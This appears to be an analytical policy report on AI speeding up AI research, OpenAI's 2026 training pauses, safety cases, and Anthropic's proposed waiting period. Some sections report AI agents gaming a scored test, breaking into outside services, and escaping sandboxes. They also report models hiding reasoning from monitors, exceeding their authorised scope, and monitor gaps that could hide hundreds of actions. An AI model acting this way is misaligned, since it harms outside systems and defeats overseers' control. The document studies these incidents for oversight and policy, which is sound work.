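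If Anthropic hired researchers faster after October 2025 than before, the extra staff would also account for some of the acceleration. METR had the headcount data to look into this, but it says it may still have given too little weight to causes other than AI. It also thinks such causes played a large part in the acceleration of late 2025, when the second slope begins. If so, AI's share over the whole year would be smaller than its share in October 2026, the month the 80% applies to.

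A change in the kind of model could also produce two slopes. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, began to appear in late 2024. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, found that they started with a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Their arrival cannot easily explain a break in October 2025, a year later. It could still inflate the ratio, because METR's baseline starts in March 2024 and averages months before reasoning models appeared with months after. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

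The index also emphasises well-specified tasks, at which models can improve faster than at work that needs judgement. In a study summarised in METR's *Notes*, software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark. A faster rise in such scores could therefore overstate the acceleration in research. But METR has also seen cases in which the index rose more slowly than the models' real-world effects, so the bias can go in either direction.

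### Why Anthropic's estimates differed

In its Risk Report of August 2026, Anthropic judged that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Mowshowitz cites an estimate of at least 1.5 from the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September. METR's factor of two can be consistent with the August report because the two use different baselines. Anthropic compared its research with what it could have done at the same time without AI, while METR compared it with the past. If 80% of the acceleration is attributed to AI, METR's figures imply a speed-up of 1.67 on Anthropic's measure, which is also below two.

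The two organisations disagreed about the threshold. METR thought Anthropic's mid-July models had plausibly crossed it, though it agreed with the company that those models posed a low risk of catastrophe. McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who defended the redactions, wrote on the day of METR's report that many of its conclusions matched his own. In his statement, quoted by ETV Bharat, he said AI was speeding up research but that it was "hard to say exactly how much". He also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

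Five days later, in connection with its share offering, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this determination on a forecast about future models, so its research had not necessarily sped up in those five days. Buyers learned of the determination before they had to pay for their shares, but they could learn little from it about how fast Anthropic's research was moving then.

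A law based on the same idea would have to specify the baseline and whether unreleased models count, because a developer free to choose these could often decide whether the law applied to it. Including unreleased models raised the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9, and replacing the historical baseline with a hypothetical one without AI could lower METR's figure from 2 to 1.67.

### Why more code does not mean equal progress

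Companies have published other measures of automation that are easier to collect, and several show much larger changes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had between 2021 and 2025.

Suppose a researcher spends two days of a five-day project writing code and three choosing experiments and interpreting results. If AI makes the coding eight times as fast, it takes a quarter of a day, the project takes 3.25 days, and the researcher completes about 1.54 times as many projects. If each project needs the same amount of code as before, the researcher's code output also rises only 1.54-fold. For it to rise eightfold, each project must contain eight times as much code. Writing that much takes two days, so each project still takes five days, and any benefit depends on what the additional code is for.

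| What happens to the code | Rise in code | Rise in research output |
|---|---|---|
| Each project needs the same code as before | 1.54 times | 1.54 times |
| Each project gets eight times the code, but the extra adds nothing | 8 times | None |
| More code partly makes up for other work | 8 times | about 2.3 times |

The last row uses a standard formula from economics, in which output rises with the amount of code to the power of 0.4, the share of working time that coding used to take. Eight times as much code therefore gives about 2.3 times the output (8^0.4 ≈ 2.3). In this formula, extra code can partly replace other work. For example, a researcher might write code for many variants of an experiment instead of spending a day deciding which one to run.

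Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used models of this kind to argue that Anthropic's eightfold rise in code implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled its researchers' output. His argument relies on the amount of code actually produced. A commenter on his post worked out that if other work took half of researchers' time and strictly limited what they could do, and if nobody wasted code, total code could at most double. An eightfold rise suggests that researchers have found uses for the extra code. However, Kwa assumes that a line of code is as useful and as concise as before AI, which is doubtful when code takes almost no effort to produce. He notes that colleagues at METR disagree with him and that Claude had checked his mathematics but no other person had.

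The share of code that AI writes has the same weakness, because it doesn't measure how valuable the code is. Anthropic's figure of over 80% in May 2026 would be the same whether its engineers spent an hour a week or most of their time writing the rest.

Anthropic's other measure, the share of research and development that AI completes with only high-level supervision, bears more directly on whether AI is speeding up research. It stood at 26% in August. If that work took people no time and they did the other 74% no faster than before, output would rise by a factor of 1/0.74, or about 1.35, which is less than a doubling. This fits what Anthropic's staff told METR, that the gains come mainly from AI assisting people and less from AI working by itself. A rising share could still matter a great deal later, since the same calculation gives a factor of ten at 90%.

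OpenAI describes its progress by what its systems can do. According to The Indian Express, it says it is "making strong progress" towards an AI researcher by March 2028. Reaching that goal would show that a system could do certain research tasks, but not how much the company had sped up.

### What staff think AI does for them

Anthropic's staff gave the highest figures. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model estimated on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was twice the gain staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered them with little effort and one person's gain does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic in May for relying on survey results, objecting to the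 small sample and the framing of the questions, and citing its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

Other workers report much smaller gains. In a METR survey of 349 technical workers, described in METR's *Featured Research*, the median self-reported change in the value of their work was between 1.4 and 2 times. METR saw reasons to doubt even these figures. Anthropic's staff have better models and more computing power than most people, so some of the difference could be real.

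Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that if everybody at Anthropic worked four times as fast, AI progress would be only about 1.75 times as fast, because researchers would still have to wait for experiments and share the same chips. If the same relationship held for larger gains, staff working 12 times as fast would make progress about 2.7 times as fast. The polls could therefore be accurate without contradicting METR's range, but they could also be several times too high. The Redwood post's own guess was that staff were working about 1.55 times as fast, which would make progress only about 1.2 times as fast. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of between 1.15 and 1.3 times for 2026. METR's central estimate is well above both figures, though the lower end of its range, 1.3, is not.

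### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

AI progress will keep accelerating only if each improvement leads to a larger one in the next round, which a doubling does not show. Cunningham and colleagues analyse this using elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Burtsev describes their condition for continued acceleration as closely related to his own, with the same threshold of 1.

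Suppose better AI raises a company's capabilities 10% above where they would otherwise have been. If the feedback ratio is 0.5, that gain adds another 5% in the next development cycle, then 2.5%, and the total approaches 20%. The company stays ahead of where it would have been, but the gap stops widening. If the ratio is 1.2, the additions are 12%, then 14.4%, and they keep growing as long as the ratio stays above 1. After one cycle, the total gain would be 15% in the first case and 22% in the second, a difference that the uncertainty in METR's index could easily hide.

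Cunningham and colleagues did not find feedback that strong in the historical estimates, and thought it would require something more, such as AI systems doing research themselves. The information METR received suggests that AI systems had begun to do this only to a limited extent by October 2026, though METR saw signs that their autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. METR also found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It is not confident about this finding, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study as it received more detailed information.

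Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation from METR's findings puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Benjamin Todd, whom he quotes, extrapolated from Anthropic's automation data and projected that AI would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Both forecasts assume that the recent trend will continue. Burtsev's analysis suggests that a better test than the slope of a benchmark would be to estimate, over several development cycles, how much each improvement in AI speeds up the next and how much harder research is getting. Anthropic has some of the data for this test, but it removed much of what METR found most useful from the report.

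## OpenAI's training pauses of 2026

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI stopped or postponed some of its most advanced work several times after security failures, in one case also because a new model was dangerously good at hacking. It never cited its own thresholds for AI self-improvement as the reason.

OpenAI described the first three pauses below in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026). The terms of the fourth come mainly from The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

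| When | What stopped | What continued | What came before the restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| From July | Frontier models running in research clusters where they could execute code or reach the internet | Work without those abilities | New controls, applied to one type of work at a time |
| Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Other research and work on products | Stronger isolation, attempts to break it, and wider monitoring |
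| Until 28 August | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Smaller training runs and evaluations | New safety and security requirements |
| 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of the most capable models, and their internal use with tools | Probably service to customers | Break-out tests by AI agents, repairs, and better monitoring and shutdown systems |

OpenAI made each of these decisions itself.

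### The July intrusion and the August pause

Over a weekend in July, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face also got into four other services, which OpenAI did not name (Fortune, 2026). METR investigated the incident and found that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents took part, mainly to find out how their cybersecurity test was scored. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, puts the number of separate actions at more than 17,000.

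OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, points out that the agents did follow one rule, which was not to trick people into giving them access. But they broke the spirit of other values they had learned in training. He sees this as a failure of generalisation, since training had covered some situations well and the agents did not show the same restraint in new ones.

OpenAI soon had a second reason to slow down. On 7 August it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached the company's Critical threshold for cyber security. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. This capability threshold contributed to the August slowdown, but it concerned hacking rather than AI research. Astra had played no part in the July attack.

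During the pause, OpenAI extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its stronger models use tools. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. After the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that nothing is wrong. An agent might have about an hour before anyone had to stop it, enough time for a few hundred actions at the average pace of the July attack.

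OpenAI also tested whether Astra would repeat what the agents had done in July. It gave models the hardest tasks from the same evaluation and left them an opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead. In tests without production safeguards, an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to attack them 56% of the time, and Astra never did. This is encouraging, but the test reproduced a failure OpenAI already knew about.

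Neither announcement mentions outside approval for restarting. OpenAI wrote only that it intended to involve external organisations as its approach developed. Not For Private Gain argues in a letter that one outside check already existed, because state attorneys general had secured commitments from OpenAI about safety and security decisions when it restructured. The group includes in these decisions how quickly staff resumed training and evaluation after partial fixes. On this reading, OpenAI's nonprofit parent must answer for those decisions. That would give the attorneys general grounds to question a restart afterwards, a much weaker check than requiring their approval first.

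### Pachocki's view on slowing down

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Three days later, Pachocki (2026) wrote in *An Alien Mind* that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until developers share safety standards, and he wants those standards to become mandatory. Auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce them.

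His main technical worry is that OpenAI is losing its best way of watching its models. OpenAI has tried not to reward or punish what reasoning models write in their chain of thought, the working they produce before an answer, so that they have no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. Pachocki gives three reasons why this works less well than it used to:

- Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, which OpenAI does have to supervise.
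- They are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning.
- Better pretraining lets them do more without writing out any reasoning.

Pachocki nevertheless directs OpenAI's research towards recursive self-improvement, because he believes it is the only way to stay at the frontier. He adds that he does not think the field as a whole should greatly accelerate this research, a position that resembles Anthropic's call for a joint slowdown. He also promises that OpenAI will unilaterally withhold further scaling "as needed", but he does not specify what level of monitoring or alignment would require it to do so.

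Pachocki also gives the best argument he knows against slowing down, which is that people will need powerful, aligned AI to defend against other AI. It could secure infrastructure, stop rogue agents and help invent new protections. The argument is strongest for cyber security, where he sees little time to fix critical systems before attackers have comparable models. But it supports using good models for defence more clearly than it supports training the next one at full speed, and Pachocki warns against letting it become an excuse for recklessness.

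On the day its chief scientist's essay appeared, OpenAI reported that its researchers were getting 3.1 days of machine work for each day they worked, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. People still set the priorities, and more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours needed a person to intervene at least once, as Fortune (2026) reported in September.

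### The September pause and the shelved release

On 20 September, about three weeks after OpenAI restarted its largest run, a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped the affected run, then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as their internal use with tools. Its description of the restart mentions reinforcement learning and internal use but not pretraining, so some pretraining may have continued.

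To test its repairs, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of the research environments. The agents succeeded, finding unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own configuration, moving between systems and reaching the live internet. OpenAI fixed the problems they found, barred internet access from the training environments and resumed training on 1 October, after an 11-day pause. It reported that the tests had found no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from the monitors, but did not claim that escape was impossible.

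OpenAI disclosed that it had restarted training on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research had published a separate review from earlier in the year that found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. Outside reviewers could find faults when OpenAI gave them access, but they did not decide whether it was ready to restart.

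OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Reuters relayed on 28 September. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had praised the previous version, GPT-6 Astra, for staying within its scope. Good results for one model evidently do not guarantee good results for its successor, even when the same company trains both within months. This matters for recursive self-improvement because developers might rely on a well-behaved model to help build the next one.

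### A safety case before training continues

On 28 September, while the pause was still in force, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case like those used in aviation and nuclear power, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the risk of an activity is acceptable.

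A safety case starts with the claim that must be true and breaks it into smaller claims that people can test. For a training run, the main claim might be that the model will not cause serious harm outside the company. OpenAI's three safeguards suggest dividing this into three claims: the model is unlikely to attempt an attack (alignment), it could not get out if it tried (security), and staff would stop it in time if it did get out (monitoring). Tests like those on Astra would support the first claim, break-out attempts would support the second, and drills would support the third.

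Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the three safeguards fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in 1,000. But a model skilled enough to break out may also be skilled enough to evade the monitors. If monitoring fails half the time when the other two have failed, all three fail together one time in 200, which is five times as often. The flaw that could have hidden hundreds of actions shows why a reviewer would have to test the safeguards together as well as one by one.

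Under the proposed safety cases, a developer may continue only once it has shown that the risk is acceptable, whereas a capability threshold lets it continue until tests show that a model is dangerous. This would help when a capability is hard to measure, as AI's contribution to research is. But a developer under pressure can accept a poor argument of its own. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and admits that AI models are harder to analyse than aircraft or reactors, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, it reported that it had begun to use safety cases. An outside body with the power to reject a case would make the rule binding. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, had asked for mandatory national safety rules in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026).

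### Altman and Brockman's proposed limit

On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published an essay called *People must remain in control of the future*. It proposed two principles for standards that all frontier developers would share. The first would limit how much smarter than people superintelligence may become, though the limit could rise as safety methods improve. The second would require developers to show they have sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds, according to the summary in The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026).

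The first principle extends the usual concern about misaligned AI to perfectly aligned systems, which Altman and Brockman argue could also be outside human control if they were far beyond human understanding. They do not think developers alone should decide where the limit lies, according to Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026). Altman called the proposal a high-level idea whose details "will matter a lot", in a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

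They suggest basing the thresholds on perplexity and other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, with lower numbers meaning better prediction. If a model gives the correct token a probability of 1/2 in one place and 1/8 in another, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is its inverse, 4. OpenAI has begun publishing its own progress on this measure, although competitors could learn from it.

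One advantage of perplexity is that a developer can calculate it before a model starts acting in the world. It may also be relevant to the first threshold, which Altman and Brockman want to base on whether people can still monitor the model. Pachocki's third reason is that better pretraining lets models do more without visible reasoning, and perplexity tracks improvements in pretraining. But OpenAI's published figures cover base models, which have had no reinforcement learning, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI #197*. A limit based on those figures alone would miss whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning, the stage that OpenAI repeatedly had to pause. Companies would also need to use the same test text and adjust for differences in how their models divide it into tokens. No perplexity score corresponds to a given distance above human intelligence, so someone would still have to choose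 the limit.

### Cost and competition

OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" in August, and Altman and Brockman said the September pause had a "real competitive cost". The pauses lasted two weeks and 11 days, or 25 days in total, which suggests that the setback was moderate. If training efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, as Chan and colleagues estimate, even a complete stop for 25 days would have set OpenAI back by less than a fifth of a doubling. Holding back the largest run added to the delay.

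The new safeguards may be a greater burden than the pauses in the long run. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the monitored models. Over a year, the extra computing power equals what those models use in about 73 days.

Research also continued during the August slowdown. In mid-August, while OpenAI was still holding back its largest run, the number of experiments per researcher reached its highest level since January 2025. Many of these may have been small, but a pause in large training runs seems to leave much of AI-assisted AI research unaffected.

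It is hard to tell whether rivals gained from the pauses. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after the second pause began, but it must have trained most or all of that model earlier, and it had also interrupted some of its own training that summer. By late November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, and Google had released Gemini Neon, which had drawn very positive feedback according to Mowshowitz in *AI #196*. He found GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent than its predecessor but less useful in many ways, and mostly kept using Opus 5.5. One user's preference doesn't show that pausing caused OpenAI to lose ground. The releases show that OpenAI could stop for a few weeks and remain a leading developer.

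The pauses were poorly suited to getting others to pause too. OpenAI announced the two-week pause after the fact, and it disclosed the October restart 22 days late. A rival that paused in response to the September announcement could have spent those three weeks waiting for a company that was already training again. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, such a delay makes it harder for competitors to sustain a slow pace together.

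Incidents also make it easier for a developer to pause training. Hugging Face had reported the July attack to law enforcement, and OpenAI had a specific fault to repair and a clear point at which the repair would be finished. Faster AI research presents no such fault or endpoint. When OpenAI reported on 6 September that agents were doing a growing share of its research, it did not announce a pause, and the large training run it had restarted nine days earlier continued.

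## The proposed waiting period before a new model may help build the next

A waiting period is a fixed time during which a developer may not use a new model to build more capable ones. It would apply whenever a developer finished a stronger model, even if nothing had gone wrong, unlike OpenAI's pause, which followed an incident. In November 2026 Dario Amodei proposed that US law require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic started its own 14-day trial.

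### The employees' letter and Amodei's first essay

The proposal came out of a broader campaign to slow AI down. ChinaTalk's podcast *ModelTalk* dates the employees' open letter "Pacing the Frontier" to the end of July 2026. More than 1,300 people signed it, according to *Should we pace AI self improvement*, an article from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank. Pacing means slowing the development of AI capabilities to gain time for precautions, such as better alignment and stricter security at biological laboratories.

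Dean Ball, who signed the letter, explained that he and most of the signers he knows want a temporary slowdown, to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*). This would be a slowdown because these signers expect AI progress to speed up even more.

Amodei (2026) took up the letter's slogan on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which gives two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that the Hugging Face incident had convinced him that a group of agents with the same faults and greater abilities could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within six to 12 months such a group could take over much of the internet's computing equipment.

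Amodei saw little sense in a slowdown in 2023 because he did not know what anyone would do with the time. Models were then too weak to deceive people or carry out attacks, and studying them for those dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can examine. Amodei thinks even one or two extra years of alignment work, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk.

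His plan had three steps. Companies would let outside evaluators work inside them, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. The second step needs help from governments because competitors that agree to slow down may be breaking competition law.

Altman wrote that he agreed about pacing and would also bring in evaluators. Musk replied, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither reply endorsed the whole plan. Some members of Congress wanted more. The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026) reports that Ted Lieu asked Amodei to certify that Anthropic could switch off its models and agents, now and in the future.

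### Embedded evaluators

Outsiders cannot easily check whether a company obeys a limit on how it uses its own models. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* objects to Amodei's comparison with SALT, the American and Soviet talks on limiting nuclear missiles, because satellites could count missiles but cannot show what the chips in a data centre are doing.

Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, outside specialists who would work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. They would check that the company follows its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. He borrowed the idea from banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that evaluators could check companies' claims "at the level of nuts and bolts".

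Such evaluators could check a waiting period more easily than a general limit on speed. METR needed weeks of analysis to estimate how fast Anthropic was progressing, and the result had a wide margin of error. To check that a company has waited, an evaluator mainly needs to know when training finished and what staff have used the model for since. Computer logs should show both, provided the evaluator can see all of them.

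That condition may not hold. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz praises Anthropic and OpenAI for letting evaluators in but reports that neither has given them the full access it promised, partly to protect its intellectual property. Evaluators are also scarce. The ChinaTalk podcast discusses METR's "monopoly on trust" and the $10 million available to CAISI, the US government's AI testing body. Checking several companies continuously would take far more people than one study of one company.

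### The five principles and the 14-day trial

Amodei published his second essay on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls for legislation based on five principles. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Reset to Zero*, summarises them and notes that they would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they started training a frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
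- Government or licensed private testers would examine models and could block both their release and internal training.
- Embedded evaluators would work inside the companies.
- Companies would observe a waiting period before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
- Companies could not train or deploy models beyond certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had kept up.

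The waiting period is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, which Amodei calls "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do". He thinks today's models can't do it, but models in the near future may be able to. A qualified agency could extend the 60-to-90-day waiting period, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

For 14 days after Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier, its own rule bars staff from using the model for research meant to make future models more capable. They may still use it for safety and security work. Anthropic may lengthen the period. Amodei argues that even a short wait prevents a new model from being used immediately to build its successor, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself*. He describes both the trial and the six-week delay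 to Anthropic's next model as experiments, not permanent commitments.

### How a wait slows the loop

In an example with invented numbers, a company takes 180 days to build its first model, and each later build takes half as long as the one before because the newest model helps. The tenth build takes about eight hours, and all ten together take about 360 days. The total would never exceed 360 days, however many more builds followed.

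If the company has to wait after each of the first nine builds and does nothing towards the next model in the meantime, the total rises to about 486 days with 14-day waits, 900 with 60-day waits and 1,170 with 90-day waits. The wait also sets a minimum time for each generation. Even if building shrinks to a few hours, new models can't appear more than about 26 times a year with a 14-day wait, six times with a 60-day wait and four times with a 90-day wait.

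A real company would keep working during the wait. Anthropic's rule and the proposed law would restrict only the new model, so staff could go on building the next model with an older one. The totals are quite different if they do, assuming that each older model works at its own slower pace and that the company switches to a better model as soon as that model's wait ends.

| Wait after each model | Ten builds if work stops during waits | Ten builds if older models keep working |
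|---|---|---|
| None | 360 days | 360 days |
| 14 days | 486 days | about 407 days |
| 60 days | 900 days | about 516 days |
| 90 days | 1,170 days | about 574 days |

If older models keep working, the waiting period no longer guarantees a minimum time between new models. With a 60-day wait, the last three models arrive between six and 11 days apart, because models that have finished their wait are fast enough to build several successors while the newest ones are still waiting. The wait still prevents a runaway within days of a breakthrough, since no model can speed up research until 60 days after its completion. To guarantee a minimum time between models, a law would also have to limit how often a company may train a new frontier model.

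The advantage of letting older models work during the wait is that the setback then depends on how strong the feedback is. If a new model makes research only 10% faster, a 60-day wait sets the company back by about five days. If it doubles the speed of research, the setback is 30 days, and if it makes research ten times as fast, 54 days. A company whose models contribute little to its research would therefore lose little time.

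The illustration leaves out limits on computing power. Anthropic itself suggested in June that chip production, power grids and network connections may constrain progress more than intelligence does, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down* (2026). A frontier training run can't shrink to eight hours just because AI writes the code faster. The steady halving of build times is also optimistic about AI progress. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger even to sustain itself. By his estimate, build times would not keep falling at this rate, and the wait would guard against something that isn't about to happen, though it would also do little harm.

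Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. A control rod absorbs neutrons, so each split atom causes fewer others to split. The wait, however, only lengthens each cycle without weakening the feedback. In the earlier example from Burtsev's model, adding 90 days of complete inactivity to each six-month cycle would increase the minimum time for a gain to double from ten months to about 15, but the gains would keep growing. The wait gives people more time to notice the growth and respond, but something else has to stop it.

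### What counts as a new model

A law imposing a waiting period would have to define which models it covers. "Significantly more capable" requires a measure and a cut-off, and Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who appears on the ChinaTalk podcast, argues that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still prefers pacing to a pause. Anthropic's phrase, a model that "advances the frontier", is also ambiguous. If it refers to the industry's frontier, a company in second place could use each new model immediately to help build the next, as long as the new model did not overtake the leader's.

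Companies could also avoid the wait by advancing in small steps. Suppose a law applied to any model that scored at least five points above its predecessor on an agreed index. A company that improved its model by four points at a time would never have to wait. Regulators could close this gap by comparing each model with the last one that had gone through a waiting period. The second four-point update would then trigger the rule, because the total gain would be eight points. But after Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index rose at a rate of 28.8 points per year. A company improving at that rate would gain five points about every two months, so it would almost always have a model in a 60-day waiting period.

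If the waiting period starts when training ends, a company could use a nearly finished version for research and declare the training complete later. A rule would therefore have to cover unfinished versions that already meet the definition. It would also have to address changes that can make an existing model a much better researcher without further training, such as better software for coordinating agents or more computing power for each task.

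### Work relabelled as safety research

The exemption for safety work is reasonable because a new model may be the best tool its developer has for finding its faults. But safety work is hard to separate from work that makes models more capable. A method that catches errors in a training run makes the run safer and probably makes the resulting model stronger.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic draws this line itself and that no outsider can watch it do so. The article compares the 14-day rule to a file of written instructions that a coding agent can ignore, and contrasts such instructions with a technical block that stops the forbidden action. Anthropic could build such a block by giving only safety teams access to the new model and recording every job they run.

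Even honest safety teams would learn things that help with capabilities. A stricter exemption could let them use the new model at once but keep its code and results out of the next model's training until the wait ended. That would remove much of the benefit of relabelling, though researchers would still remember what they had learned. It would also delay some safety improvements, so the rule would need an exception for urgent repairs.

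### What regulators would do with the time

Amodei wants the wait to keep people active in AI development and give them time for longer safety tests and better protections, according to Oikonomikos Tachydromos' *Anthropic: Καθυστερεί η προεκπαίδευση του νέου μοντέλου* (2026), a Greek news report. Whether 60 to 90 days is enough depends on what evaluators need to find out. METR spent 11 weeks (77 days) on a single issue at Anthropic, even with the company's help. A review of one model could be quicker if evaluators already worked inside the company and knew its systems. Fourteen days would be enough to run prepared tests but not to investigate a surprising result.

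The proposed wait would end automatically unless the agency extended it, so an agency with too few staff would have to either let models through without fully examining them or routinely extend the wait. The agency would also need a standard to apply. If the law did not specify what a company must show before using a new model to help build the next, officials could reach opposite decisions on similar models, and companies would have little idea what to prepare. The safety cases OpenAI proposed in September could provide such a standard.

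Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project doubt that any review of individual models can work, because neither scientists nor regulators know how to reliably predict what a model might do later. They warn that companies would "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval", as quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It's Not Enough* (2026). This is a strong objection to treating the end of a waiting period as proof of safety, but a weaker one to the wait itself, which slows recursive self-improvement even when the tests find nothing. A law could reduce the risk of false assurance by stating that completing the wait does not certify a model as safe.

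### Critics who find the limit too weak

Andrew Yoon, head of research at the AI safety non-profit CivAI, called the proposed waiting periods "too fast". He thinks the industry could still get dangerously close to full recursive self-improvement, and that nothing in Amodei's essay would prevent progress from accelerating dramatically. The table supports him on the wait alone, since ten generations fit into 574 days even at 90 days each. Amodei's other principles could do more, because testers could block internal training and capability thresholds could hold a company back until its safety work had caught up. How much they would slow progress depends on where lawmakers set the thresholds and whether officials are willing to use their powers.

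Others reject the whole approach and want a ban. Representative Ro Khanna had already called in September for a ban on self-improving AI, along with civil and criminal liability, and Representative Greg Casar answered the November essay by pointing to the bill he and Senator Bernie Sanders had introduced to ban superintelligence. Amodei replies that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. He cites AI's benefits, the danger that authoritarian states would develop it first, and his belief that companies can build it safely. To separate these reasons, Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. If he would, his disagreement with advocates of a ban is mainly about enforcement. Otherwise, Mowshowitz thinks he needs a much better argument that AI can be built safely than the one in the essay.

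Amodei is closer to his critics on liability. He wrote that following an AI law should not protect companies from lawsuits over harm they cause through carelessness, and that states should mostly be free to pass stricter rules than Congress does.

### Critics who fear the regulator

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, thinks the proposal puts too much trust in officials. According to Freedom Bunker, he objects that Amodei writes pages about aligning AI and none about aligning the people who would hold a kill switch over it. He also argues that rules for companies with "armies of lawyers" let the incumbents write the law and keep newcomers out. The New Indian Express connects this to the economist George Stigler's argument that industries generally acquire the regulation that governs them.

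The waiting period itself is poorly suited to protecting incumbents. It would not apply to small companies far from the frontier, and it would most hinder the company whose model sped up research the most. A newcomer that had nearly caught up would be covered, though, and would need lawyers and compliance staff that its older rivals already had. The power to extend the wait is more worrying. An agency could hold one company's model for months and let a favoured rival's through, which is the abuse that Chan and colleagues fear from a badly designed limit. Lawmakers could require the agency to publish its reasons for each extension, set a maximum length and let companies appeal to a court.

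Charlie Bullock, of the legal research organisation LawAI, agrees with many of Amodei's proposals but suspects that Anthropic will oppose them in practice. He notes that the only federal bill its lobbyists have backed was an industry draft in October. That bill would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a dangerous model only when catastrophic harm was imminent. Amodei has since promised that advocating for the five principles will be one of his top priorities. Bullock suggests testing this promise by writing the strong bill the essay describes and asking Anthropic to publicly support or oppose it.

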